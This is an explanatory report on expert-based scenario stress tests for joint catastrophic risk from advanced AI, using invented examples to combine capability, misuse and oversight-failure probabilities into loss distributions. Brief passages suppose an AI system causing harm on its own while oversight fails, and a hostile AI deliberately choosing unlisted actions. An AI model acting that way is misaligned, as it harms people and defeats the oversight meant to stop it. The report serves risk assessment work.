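# Expert-Based Scenario Stress Tests for Joint Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI

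## What the test estimates and the terms it uses

A joint-risk stress test is a structured estimate of how likely several things are to go wrong together and how large the loss would be if they did. Hardly any records of large losses from advanced AI exist, so most of the probabilities have to come from experts. The method comes from nuclear engineering, where engineers break a rare accident down into smaller failures whose probabilities they can estimate, and from financial supervision, where supervisors estimate how much banks and insurers would lose in hypothetical crises.

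The test has three factors, each of which is something that can go wrong. A dangerous capability (C) is present when an accessible AI system can do something that makes mass harm feasible. A misuse attempt (M) occurs when a person or group seriously tries to use an AI system to cause mass harm. An oversight failure (O) occurs when safeguards, monitoring and human response together fail to stop harmful use or behaviour in time. A scenario is a stated combination of these factors with an account of how it leads to harm. For example, a developer releases a highly capable model for anyone to download, a small group uses it to plan an attack, and nobody notices in time to stop it.

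Most of the factors do little damage alone. A capable system may cause no harm if nobody misuses it, and a determined attacker may cause none if the system is too weak to help. Some scenarios need only two factors, since no misuse attempt is required if a capable system behaves harmfully on its own and nobody stops it. In every case the assessor needs the probability that the factors occur together, which cannot be calculated from their separate probabilities alone.

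### The risk equation

Safety engineers define risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adopt this definition for AI from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. For deliberate attacks it helps to divide the likelihood in two. Cybersecurity analysts already do so in a framework named Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk in the way actuaries do. FAIR separates how often threats arise, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs. The equivalent for AI is:

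risk = frequency of triggering events × probability that the chain completes × size of harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious misuse attempt occurs once every five years on average, that one attempt in a hundred causes mass harm, and that the harm in that case is 5,000 units (a unit might be one death or a million dollars). Multiplying the three figures gives 0.2 × 0.01 × 5,000, or 10 units of harm a year.

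If the misuse attempt is the trigger, the chain completes when a dangerous capability and an oversight failure are both present at the time of the attempt. An assessor who sets the middle term to the probability that both are present in an ordinary year assumes, perhaps without noticing, that attackers time their attempts at random.

The harm term can also combine more than one quantity. Banks split an expected credit loss into the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the loan lost on default and the amount outstanding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, adapts this to AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches. Separating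 these factors is useful because a safeguard may reduce an incident's reach without making the incident less likely.

### Probabilities of one factor and of several

In another invented example, each of the three factors has a 10% chance of being present in a given year. These figures are marginal probabilities, meaning that each describes one factor regardless of the others. The joint probability is the chance that all three are present in the same year. The marginal probabilities alone allow it to be anywhere from zero to 10%. It would be zero if the presence of two factors ruled out the third, and 10% if all three always occurred together. It cannot be higher, because the three cannot coincide more often than any one of them occurs.

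Independence is the assumption that knowing about one factor would not change the assessor's estimate of another. The assessor can multiply the marginal probabilities only under that assumption, which here gives 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. The same three marginal probabilities are consistent with both a coincidence once in a thousand years and one every ten years, a hundredfold difference.

To find where in the range the truth lies, the assessor needs conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one factor given that another is present. The rule that connects it to the joint probability holds whether or not the factors are independent:

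P(C, M and O) = P(C) × P(M given C) × P(O given C and M)

Suppose a dangerous capability is present in 10% of years, a misuse attempt has a 30% chance in those years, and oversight has a 50% chance of failing when both the capability and an attempt are present. The joint probability is then 10% × 30% × 50%, or 1.5%. The marginal probabilities of a misuse attempt (M) and an oversight failure (O) can still be 10% each, because both are more common in years when the capability is present than in other years.

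Dependence means any departure from independence, and correlation is one numerical measure of it. For two factors that each have a 10% chance, the correlation equals their joint probability minus 1%, divided by 9%. It is zero if the factors are independent and one if they always occur together. In the example just given, C and M occur together in 3% of years, so their correlation is about 0.22. A misuse attempt is then three times as likely in a year with a dangerous capability as in the average year, even though many people would call a correlation of 0.22 weak.

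Correlations between pairs of factors can also fail to show how often three factors coincide. Suppose that each of three factors occurs in 10% of years and each pair coincides in 1%, so every correlation is zero. All three could still coincide in that same 1% of years, if the third occurs whenever the other two do. The joint probability would then be ten times the 0.1% given by multiplying the three individual probabilities.

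Factors can be dependent even if none of them brings about another, because they may share a common cause, meaning one event or condition that makes several factors occur or several safeguards fail together. For example, thieves might steal and publish the weights of a leading model, the learned numbers that make it work. Outsiders would gain a capability they lacked, would-be attackers would take an interest, and the developer could no longer monitor use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a theft has a 10% probability each year, and that each factor has a 55% chance in a year with a theft and a 5% chance in any other year. Suppose also that the three factors are independent within either kind of year. Each factor still has a marginal probability of 10%, but their joint probability is now about 1.7%, nearly all of it from the years with a theft. An expert who looked at each factor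 separately could get all three marginal probabilities right without considering the theft.

### From probabilities to losses

An average describes rare, very large harms poorly. The average of 10 units a year in the earlier example would be the same if society lost exactly 10 units every year, but the two cases call for different preparation. Assessors therefore work out a loss distribution, which lists the possible losses and the probability of each. The example below is invented and covers one year.

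| Outcome | Loss (units) | Probability | Probability of this loss or less | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Contained incident | 10 | 8% | 98% | 0.8 |
| Serious incident | 100 | 1.5% | 99.5% | 1.5 |
| Catastrophe | 5,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 25 |

The expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. In this table it is 27.3 units. More than 90% of that comes from the last row, so the expected loss is most sensitive to errors in that row's small probability.

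Value at risk is the smallest loss that has at least a stated probability of not being exceeded. At 99% it is 100 units, because the chance of losing 100 or less is 99.5%, while the chance of losing 10 or less is only 98%. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, 50,000 units instead of 5,000, value at risk at 99% would still be 100, because it depends on where the worst 1% of cases begins, not on how bad they get.

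Expected shortfall fixes this by averaging the losses in the worst cases, where the share of cases counted is stated in advance. In the table, the worst 1% consists of the 0.5% chance of losing 5,000 units and another 0.5% from the row above, with a loss of 100, so the average is 2,550. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the average would be 25,050. Expected shortfall is the more informative number for catastrophic risk, but it also depends more on the assessor's guess about the size of the largest loss, which is the least well known.

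Common causes matter most in this region of the distribution. Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their mathematical model, that when all of a firm's AI agents rely on one underlying AI model, expected shortfall per agent has a floor that adding more agents cannot lower. A fault in the shared model hits every agent at once, so the agents' failures do not average out as car accidents do for a motor insurer.

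### Fixing the events or giving them probabilities

In a supervisory stress test, the regulator chooses a set of events, tells firms to assume those events have happened, and asks for the resulting loss. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, ran one called the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test (DyGIST) in May 2026. The Bank of England says its periodic insurance tests assess the resilience of participating firms under the same "severe but plausible" scenarios.

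The PRA's original design statement, which the Bank of England issued when it still planned the exercise for 2025, provides for one scenario with several events, the same for every firm. Firms were to respond to the events in sequence over three weeks as if they were real, send a first estimate of the financial impact after each event, and submit revised figures some weeks later. The statement does not require firms to estimate probabilities and includes none for the sequence. In a later notice, the Bank confirmed the May 2026 start and withheld the final scenarios until the live phase.

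The events were a global market downturn, a cyberattack that halted manufacturing, an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, an Atlantic hurricane and a UK windstorm, according to Lister's *PRA DyGIST stress test update*, an account from Moody's, a modelling firm that advised participants. For the market downturn, the PRA asked firms to assume that a severe market stress had taken place. It therefore set the probability of the event to 100% and asked what followed.

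Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports the results that the PRA published on 23 November. None of the 25 participating insurers fell below its Solvency Capital Requirement, the capital it must hold under the rules. This requirement is a value at risk, set so that an insurer can absorb its losses in all but the worst 0.5% of years. The market downturn reduced capital the most, from 183% of the requirement to 158% across the sector. Reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy from other insurers, reduced gross losses from the insured events by about 72%.

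These figures measure how much the firms would lose if the events happened. They don't show whether the events are likely enough to deserve attention, a question the industry raised. *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) reports that a director of the International Underwriting Association told Reuters the sequence was "very unlikely" in so short a time. This objection carries limited weight against DyGIST, because the PRA designed the exercise mainly to examine how firms manage a crisis, and the crisis doesn't have to be probable for that purpose. The objection would carry more weight if someone used such a test to decide how to divide spending among dangers. That decision requires probabilities, and governments and AI developers would want a joint-risk test for decisions of this kind.

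DyGIST also revealed two difficulties that are worse for AI. First, some insurers counted on reinsurance or capital that they shared with other companies in their group. A crisis that hits several of those companies at once can use up this protection, and the exercise did not establish whether the group could pay if they all called for help. Second, insurers' loss estimates for the cyberattack varied considerably. Business Quarter reports that insurers relied heavily on professional judgement because they had little history to go on.

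### The worst case over weighted scenarios

A weighting is any assignment of probabilities to the four rows of the loss table. Both kinds of test calculate the expected loss under each weighting in a chosen set and report the largest.

If the set holds only the original probabilities, the result is the ordinary expected loss of 27.3. If the set also holds the weightings that put 100% on a single row, the result is 5,000, the loss in the worst row. A supervisor who stipulates that the catastrophe has happened gets the same number. Expected shortfall lies between the two. For the worst 1% of cases, it is the result when the set holds every weighting that gives no row more than 100 times its original probability. The probability of the catastrophe can then rise from 0.5% to at most 50%, the other 50% goes to the next-worst row, and the expected loss is 2,550, the same figure found by averaging.

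Nagaraj and Lee use a softer version, in which the assessor can choose any weighting but incurs a penalty that grows with the weighting's distance from the original. They show that the worst case in their dynamic model then equals an entropic risk measure, a kind of average that inflates large losses exponentially before combining them.

A test built on expert judgement can take its set of weightings from the experts themselves. Suppose three experts agree on the table except for the chance of catastrophe, which they put at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, with the difference taken from the "no harm" row. Their expected losses are 7.3, 27.3 and 102.3 units. An assessor can average the three or report 102.3 as the worst case that anyone on the panel believes. Reporting the worst case guards against the most worried expert being right, but it also lets one expert with an extreme answer determine the result,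 so it is sensible only if the panel is well chosen.

### Where the method comes from

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from its parts. As Jackson and colleagues recount, its analysts used diagrams called fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the component failures, human errors and outside events that could produce it. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, or an OR gate if any one is enough. An event tree starts from a first mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards, branching each time a safety system or an operator either succeeds or fails.

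Both diagrams can be applied to AI misuse. In a fault tree with mass harm at the top, an AND gate joins C, M and O. An event tree that starts from a misuse attempt branches on whether the attackers can get a capable enough system, and then on whether safeguards, monitoring and human response stop them. The probability at each branch is conditional on everything earlier on the path, so an event tree is a diagram of the rule for joint probability. In a fault tree, the risk of wrongly assuming independence arises at the AND gates, where a hurried analyst may multiply marginal probabilities.

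The analogy with reactors has limits. Engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve fails. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical methods assume such a list, whereas AI systems work in open-ended settings, produce outputs through opaque processes and can fail in ways that hide the error.

Banks and insurers began using scenarios because their loss records were too short to contain the worst events. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank capital, required banks using its most advanced method for operational risk (such as fraud and system failures) to supplement loss data with expert scenario analysis. Lloyd's of London maintains a set of disaster scenarios for the insurers in its market. According to Lister, the DyGIST earthquake matched one of these scenarios closely enough that Moody's could reuse the modelling approach.

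### What exists for AI

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of analysis. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define these methods and that specialists do not agree on what they are.

The parts of a joint test exist separately. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out some of the steps between the hazard and the harm. Published risk estimates mostly measure only what a model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but does not give a figure for harm. Touzet and colleagues also observe that work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence. Jackson and colleagues describe the same weakness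 in some FAIR-style cyber models, which often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which experts estimate the joint probability of dangerous capability, misuse attempt and oversight failure, and their estimates are used to calculate a loss distribution. The literature is young and scattered across several disciplines, so one may have gone unnoticed, and companies or governments may hold unpublished ones.

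The most similar proposals provide parts of the method. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compare two of them. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios step by step. The other sets thresholds for acceptable risk using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability conditional on those that influence it. A third, by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts nuclear-style risk assessment to AI and places risks in bands instead of giving each a single probability. Nagaraj and Lee develop the mathematics of common causes furthest, but the numbers in their monograph are illustrative, and they name calibration against real data as the central problem they leave open.

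## Choosing the factors, scenarios and loss scale

Before asking experts for probabilities, an assessor has to define the events they will judge. This means choosing a time horizon, a unit of loss and a threshold for catastrophe, then defining the factors and writing the scenarios that connect them to harm. To illustrate what each choice does, suppose a government risk office wants a joint-risk test of advanced AI for the next five years. All definitions and loss figures in this example are invented.

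### The time horizon

Published studies use different time horizons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates harm over one year. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that questioned experts over several rounds, covers 2025 to 2030. A one-year probability can be converted to a five-year one only if the probability stays the same every year and each year's outcome is independent of the others. Under those conditions, 2% a year becomes 9.6% over five years. Neither condition fits AI well, because the systems change so much over five years.

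In a joint test, the horizon also affects what "together" means. Suppose three independent factors each have a 10% chance of occurring in any one year. The chance that all three occur in the same year at least once in five years is about 0.5%, while the chance that each occurs at some point in the five years is about 6.9%. Most of the difference comes from five-year periods in which the factors are never present together, such as when an attempt occurs in the first year and the capability arrives in the fourth.

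The invented office counts a factor as present if it occurs at any time in the five years, and assumes that factors present in the same period overlap for long enough to act together. This assumption is fairly reasonable for a capability, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but less so for an oversight failure that lasts two days. The office's results will therefore somewhat overstate the harm from factors occurring together.

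The horizon also limits the choice of scenarios. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection leans towards kinds of attack that have happened before, but argue that novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. An assessor with a five-year horizon can't use that argument.

### What counts as a loss

Murray and colleagues measure harm in US dollars because they tested their method on cyberattacks, where most of the damage is economic. If a test also covers biological weapons, the assessor has to count deaths too, and must give each death a monetary value to put deaths and economic damage on one scale. The invented office uses $10 million per death.

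*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sorts harms into six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points at each level for deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other harms. An assessor can then rank an epidemic and a financial crash on the same scale without putting an explicit price on a life. The scale still implies a price, because placing a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level treats them as roughly equal. Broad levels also make averages imprecise. If one level covers a tenfold range of losses, an expected shortfall calculated from it could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten.

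The assessor must also decide how much of the knock-on damage to count. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company describes a scenario with about $100 billion of direct damage and trillions of dollars in knock-on effects. The company sells AI insurance and benefits if customers expect large losses, so its figures need independent support. Even if both figures are too high, they illustrate how including knock-on effects can make the estimated loss from one event more than ten times larger.

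Insurers usually count only some of the losses from a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) reproduces a scenario that a US government programme on terrorism insurance sent to insurers, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The programme asked for property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation claims within the contaminated zone, so the total would exclude losses at a factory in another state that lost its supplier. This boundary makes sense for an insurer that wants to know what it would have to pay, but a government also bears uninsured losses. The invented office therefore counts direct and knock-on losses worldwide.

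### The threshold for catastrophe

Experts often find it easier to estimate the chance of "a catastrophe" than to describe a range of losses, so surveys and laws set a threshold for what counts as one. These thresholds differ widely. SB 53 is a California law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and skilled forecasters. The last column of the table gives the money threshold divided by the number of casualties, which is the exchange rate between money and casualties that each definition implies.

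| Definition | Casualties | Money | Implied value of one casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| MIT Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, lower | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, higher | 10% of humanity | None | None |

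The MIT definition and the lower Forecasting Research Institute definition use the same money threshold, but their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would be a catastrophe under the institute's lower definition but fall far short of one under MIT's. MIT also counts "civilization-scale intangible harms", such as the collapse of democratic norms, which have no equivalent in the other definitions.

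Estimates made on different thresholds can't be averaged, even if the experts agree about everything. Suppose each unit in the earlier one-year loss table is worth $1 billion. An expert who believes that table would put the chance of losing more than $1 billion at 10%, and the chance of losing more than $100 billion at 0.5%. Their average, 5.25%, is not the probability of either event. Small changes in wording also matter. If asked about losses of "at least" $100 billion, the same expert would answer 2%, because the serious incident in the table costs exactly that much.

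Converting a probability estimate from one loss threshold to another requires knowing how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. Raising the threshold a hundredfold divides the probability by 100 if the chance of exceeding a loss is inversely proportional to its size, but by only ten if it is inversely proportional to its square root. The records needed to choose between these curves don't exist for AI. MIT's finding that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, if current practices continue, therefore can't be converted into a probability for the Californian threshold. At most, the chance of passing a high threshold sets a minimum for the chance of passing a lower one, provided that every event that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower.

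In a joint test, the invented office attaches a dollar loss to each combination of factors and asks experts how likely each combination is. It can then use the resulting loss distribution to calculate the chance that losses exceed any given amount, including those in the table, so it doesn't have to choose a single threshold.

### Defining the factors

A factor must be defined precisely enough that someone who knew everything that had happened by the end of the period could say whether it had occurred. "AI becomes dangerous" is too vague to meet this standard. Suppose one expert gives a dangerous capability a 60% chance and another gives it 30%. They may disagree about the future, or the first may be including models that people can use only through a developer's safeguards, while the second counts only models that anyone can download. If their definitions differ, averaging their estimates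 combines answers to two different questions.

Defining one factor so that it contains another is a different mistake. Suppose the office defined an oversight failure (O) as a failure to stop a misuse attempt (M). O could then never occur without M, so two of the eight combinations, O alone and O with a dangerous capability (C), would be impossible by definition. If an attempt has a 10% chance and oversight fails in 40% of attempts, O has a 4% chance, and so do M and O together. An assessor who multiplied the marginal probabilities of M and O would wrongly get 0.4% for the two together. Experts would also be unsure whether to answer 4% or 40% when asked how likely an oversight failure is.

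Existing risk models therefore need some adjustment. Murray and colleagues estimate the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, but this single probability mixes C with O, since a step may succeed because an AI system wrote good malicious code or because nobody was watching the network. They also describe a formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest, which multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. The formula handles dependence properly because the second and third terms are conditional. But the third term combines oversight with everything else that determines whether an attack does harm, and the formula omits harm without misuse.

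The invented office uses these definitions:

- **C:** people outside the developer can use an AI system that has passed an agreed test of its ability to guide non-specialists through the hardest steps of a mass-harm attack.
- **M:** a person or group takes a practical step towards causing mass harm with an AI system, whether or not the system is good enough to help.
- **O:** safeguards, monitoring and human response all fail to stop serious harmful use or behaviour within 48 hours. The harm may come from the AI system's own actions, or from criminals who want money and have no interest in mass harm.

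Any of the three can now occur without the others. They can still be dependent, but because of real-world causes rather than how they are worded. The 48-hour limit is arbitrary, and some attacks would be over in minutes. A real office would have to set the limit separately for each kind of harm.

### Finding the scenarios

The definitions don't explain how the factors lead to a loss, which is the job of the scenarios. Murray and colleagues, who developed their method at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, build scenarios in the first two of six steps:

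1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, which at present are mostly scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
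5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by computer, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times, to get a distribution of yearly harm.

In the first step, the analysts describe each scenario by its actor, its target and its means of attack. For cybersecurity, they take the actors from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the targets from official lists of critical infrastructure. This gives 560 combinations, far too many for experts to assess. The analysts drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour kinds of attack that have been common in the past. They then check that the remaining scenarios cover the main ways AI could help attackers, by making attacks better, more frequent or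 possible for the first time. Cybersecurity experts review the choices.

The second step involves a trade-off over detail. Experts can estimate a narrow step more easily than a whole attack, and a detailed model shows where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn that each expert may imagine a different mechanism behind a narrow step, so the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen. A detailed model can also leave out routes that experts would have considered if asked about the whole attack.

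Searching by actor works best when there is an attacker. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control over AI systems too, but most of its testing so far has been on cyberattacks. The second-largest loss in the invented example comes from a capable system that nobody is misusing, and someone who started by listing attackers could easily overlook that scenario.

Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system instead. Their assessors go through its capabilities, specialised knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the rest stayed the same. They consider harm from a system that is good at something dangerous and from one that makes mistakes. Finally, they look for pairs of items that are more dangerous together, and trace each danger with event trees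 and fault trees.

The pairwise search matters for a joint test, but it can miss threats that arise only when three or more items combine. A system described by 30 items has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. Checking every larger group would take too long, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend covering them with a catalogue of known and imagined threats. One of their examples combines advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system, which together allow attacks that no two of them would.

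They deliberately chose breadth over depth because they think a rough answer to the right question is more useful to decision-makers than "an excellent answer to the wrong question". An assessor could combine the two methods, using theirs to find scenarios and SaferAI's to quantify the most important ones.

The assessor has to remove overlaps before the second stage. Wisakanto and colleagues let their categories overlap so that no risk falls between them. This is sensible when searching for scenarios, but adding up the results then counts some events twice. Suppose a list contains "an AI-assisted cyberattack disables the power grid", with a probability of 2%, and "AI causes a failure of critical infrastructure", with 3%. There is a 1% chance of an event that fits both descriptions, and an event that fits either one costs $200 billion. Adding the two entries gives a 5% chance and an expected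 loss of $10 billion. Counting the overlap only once gives the correct figures of 4% and $8 billion.

The invented office avoids this by sorting every five-year period into exactly one of the eight combinations of C, M and O. Several stories can illustrate the same combination, but the office counts that combination's probability only once.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Scenario methods are often criticised for giving zero probability to catastrophes nobody has thought of, and this criticism applies directly to SaferAI's model. Modellers can add a "leak" term, a small probability that an event happens by a route missing from the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that they haven't included every route.

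The objection applies in a slightly different form to the invented office's test. The eight combinations cover every possible five-year period, so their probabilities add up to 100%. But the office bases the loss for each combination on the scenarios it has imagined. If AI caused a disaster without any of the three factors, perhaps by slowly undermining an economy, it would fall under "no factor", with a loss of zero.

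Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for finding more of these events. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. The organisers use the result, along with real events, to update a running estimate, then publish the story and start again. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a cheap nerve agent, produces five vials of it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the subway shuts down.

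The best part of the design is that it separates the writers from the underwriters. Writers have a reason to make a story frightening, and underwriters who didn't write it can more easily judge it very unlikely. The story's detail helps them estimate the loss but makes the probability harder to interpret. For example, the chance of a bomb at one named street corner in Atlanta, at 11:00 on a named day, is practically zero. The US programme avoided this problem by asking insurers only for losses. An assessor who also wants a probability has to specify which similar events each story represents, and make sure that no two stories represent the same events.

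The paper sorts catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined ones. In an invented example, the imagined events happen once a century and cost $500 billion, or $5 billion a year on average. An analyst who casually thought of only a fifth of this risk would count $1 billion a year and miss $4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it follows largely from their assumptions that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and that the casual analyst never does better than the organised process. They report no trial in which the procedure improved a forecast.

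It answers the objection only in part. Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where it gets a probability, but the estimate still leaves out whatever remains unimagined. The authors treat that remainder as outside their model. They also note that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the remainder, and that a hostile AI system might deliberately choose actions nobody had listed. In that case, a longer list would change which events happened without much reducing the risk from unlisted ones.

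An assessor can roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams work separately and list 20 and 15 scenarios, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, which suggests that its 15 scenarios are about half of the total, or 30. The teams have listed 25 between them, so about five are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss the same strange events, and it doesn't show how probable or severe the missing scenarios are. A real test should therefore include an "other" row, with a probability and a loss that experts are willing to defend. The invented example omits this row to keep the arithmetic simple.

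### The losses in the example

The office assigns one loss to each combination of factors. Every figure is invented and covers the whole five years.

| Factors present | What happens | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| C, M and O | Attackers use a capable system and nobody stops them in time | 1,000 |
| C and O | A capable system causes harm without a misuse attempt, and nobody stops it in time | 100 |
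| C and M | Attackers use a capable system, but responders limit the damage | 20 |
| M and O | Nobody stops the attackers in time, but their system is too weak to help much | 10 |
| O only | A less capable system causes harm for too long | 2 |
| M only | Responders stop a weak attack, at some cost in disruption and investigation | 1 |
| C only | A capable system is available and does no harm | 0 |
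| None | Nothing happens | 0 |

When all three factors occur, the loss in the table is $1,000 billion, far more than the $3 billion sum of their separate losses. C alone causes no loss, M alone causes a loss of $1 billion and O alone causes a loss of $2 billion. Adding C to an oversight failure multiplies the loss by 50, and adding it to an attempt that nobody stops multiplies the loss by 100.

Five of the eight combinations exceed SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Only the first exceeds MIT's $100 billion threshold, and C with O equals it exactly. None comes close to the death of 10% of humanity. At $10 million a life, that loss would be about 8,000 times the loss in the worst row, so the example cannot be used to estimate the chance of a disaster on that scale.

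Giving each combination a single loss also hides how much losses would vary between real cases. An attack with all three factors might cost $50 billion or $20 trillion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their model, where experts give ranges for the average damage rather than for the damage from a particular attack. They expect this to understate the risk if a few attacks are far worse than the rest, and advise modelling such extreme cases separately.

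## Asking experts for the probability of each factor

The invented office now has definitions and losses but no probabilities. It can obtain them through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. If the office only emailed a few well-known researchers and averaged their replies, the result would depend heavily on whom it asked and how each of them read the question. The steps in expert elicitation reduce such errors.

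The Delphi method is a widely used way to collect expert judgments. Experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and "strongly recommended" Delphi to companies trying to build AI as capable as people at most mental tasks.

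The office follows a variant called the IDEA protocol, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. Murray and colleagues use it in SaferAI's work on cyberattacks. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run the protocol.

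### Choosing and briefing the experts

Hemming and colleagues report that age, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of how well someone will estimate. The best predictor is a person's record on closely related questions, but organisers seldom have that record. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise recruiting anyone who can understand the questions, from as varied backgrounds as possible. They aim for 10 to 20 people, although studies show little gain beyond 6 to 12.

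The office recruits ten experts, including people who test AI models, specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity, a former police investigator, and two forecasters with good records outside AI. At an opening meeting, it goes through the questions and gives the experts a few others for practice, such as how much rain will fall next week. Until the discussion, the experts may consult anyone except one another. The office withholds its background reading until they have made their first estimates, because people anchor on numbers they have seen, even irrelevant ones.

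The briefing has to explain what a marginal probability is. If an expert estimates the chance of a misuse attempt (M) while picturing a capable system already in criminals' hands, the estimate is a conditional probability, which the office collects separately.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

For a dangerous capability (C), the office asks: "At any time from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, will people outside the developer be able to use an AI system that has passed the agreed test?" An attached page lists the test, the pass mark and the laboratory that will run it. Two specialists from outside the panel check the draft for ambiguity.

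M is harder to score because someone could take a practical step towards mass harm and never be caught. If the office counted only attempts that a court or government had confirmed, it could check the experts' answers, but it would miss the attempts that nobody noticed. Oversight is most likely to have failed in those cases, so the office would miss some of the times M coincides with an oversight failure (O), which the test is meant to measure. The office therefore keeps its broader definition and accepts that it may never be able to score the answers fully.

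### Estimating, discussing and revising

For a yes-or-no event, each expert privately gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Giving the extremes first makes experts consider why the event might be very likely or very unlikely.

For a quantity, such as the number of groups that might attempt an attack, experts also say how confident they are that their range contains the true value. The analyst then rescales all the ranges to one confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 groups and they are 60% confident that the number is between 10 and 60. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 3 to 70. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they had to state their confidence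 level, so asking for it can help even though the analyst rescales the range.

Next, the experts see a chart of everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts don't have to agree, and each then makes a second estimate in private. According to Hemming and colleagues, adding one discussion to an ordinary Delphi process makes the answers more accurate.

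In one exercise, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16, although all but one had answered 0.5 or less. After a discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from correcting one outlier, so the exercise is better evidence that discussion fixes an individual's mistake than a mistake the whole group shares.

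The office's ten experts finish with best guesses for C of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50 and 70%, which average 30%. Their best guesses for M average 10%. All these figures are invented.

### From three numbers to a distribution

To carry an expert's uncertainty through the rest of the calculation, the analyst needs a probability distribution rather than just three numbers. Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to each estimate of a probability. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β) and, if both numbers exceed 1, the peak is at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). A computer searches for the α and β that best match the expert's answers.

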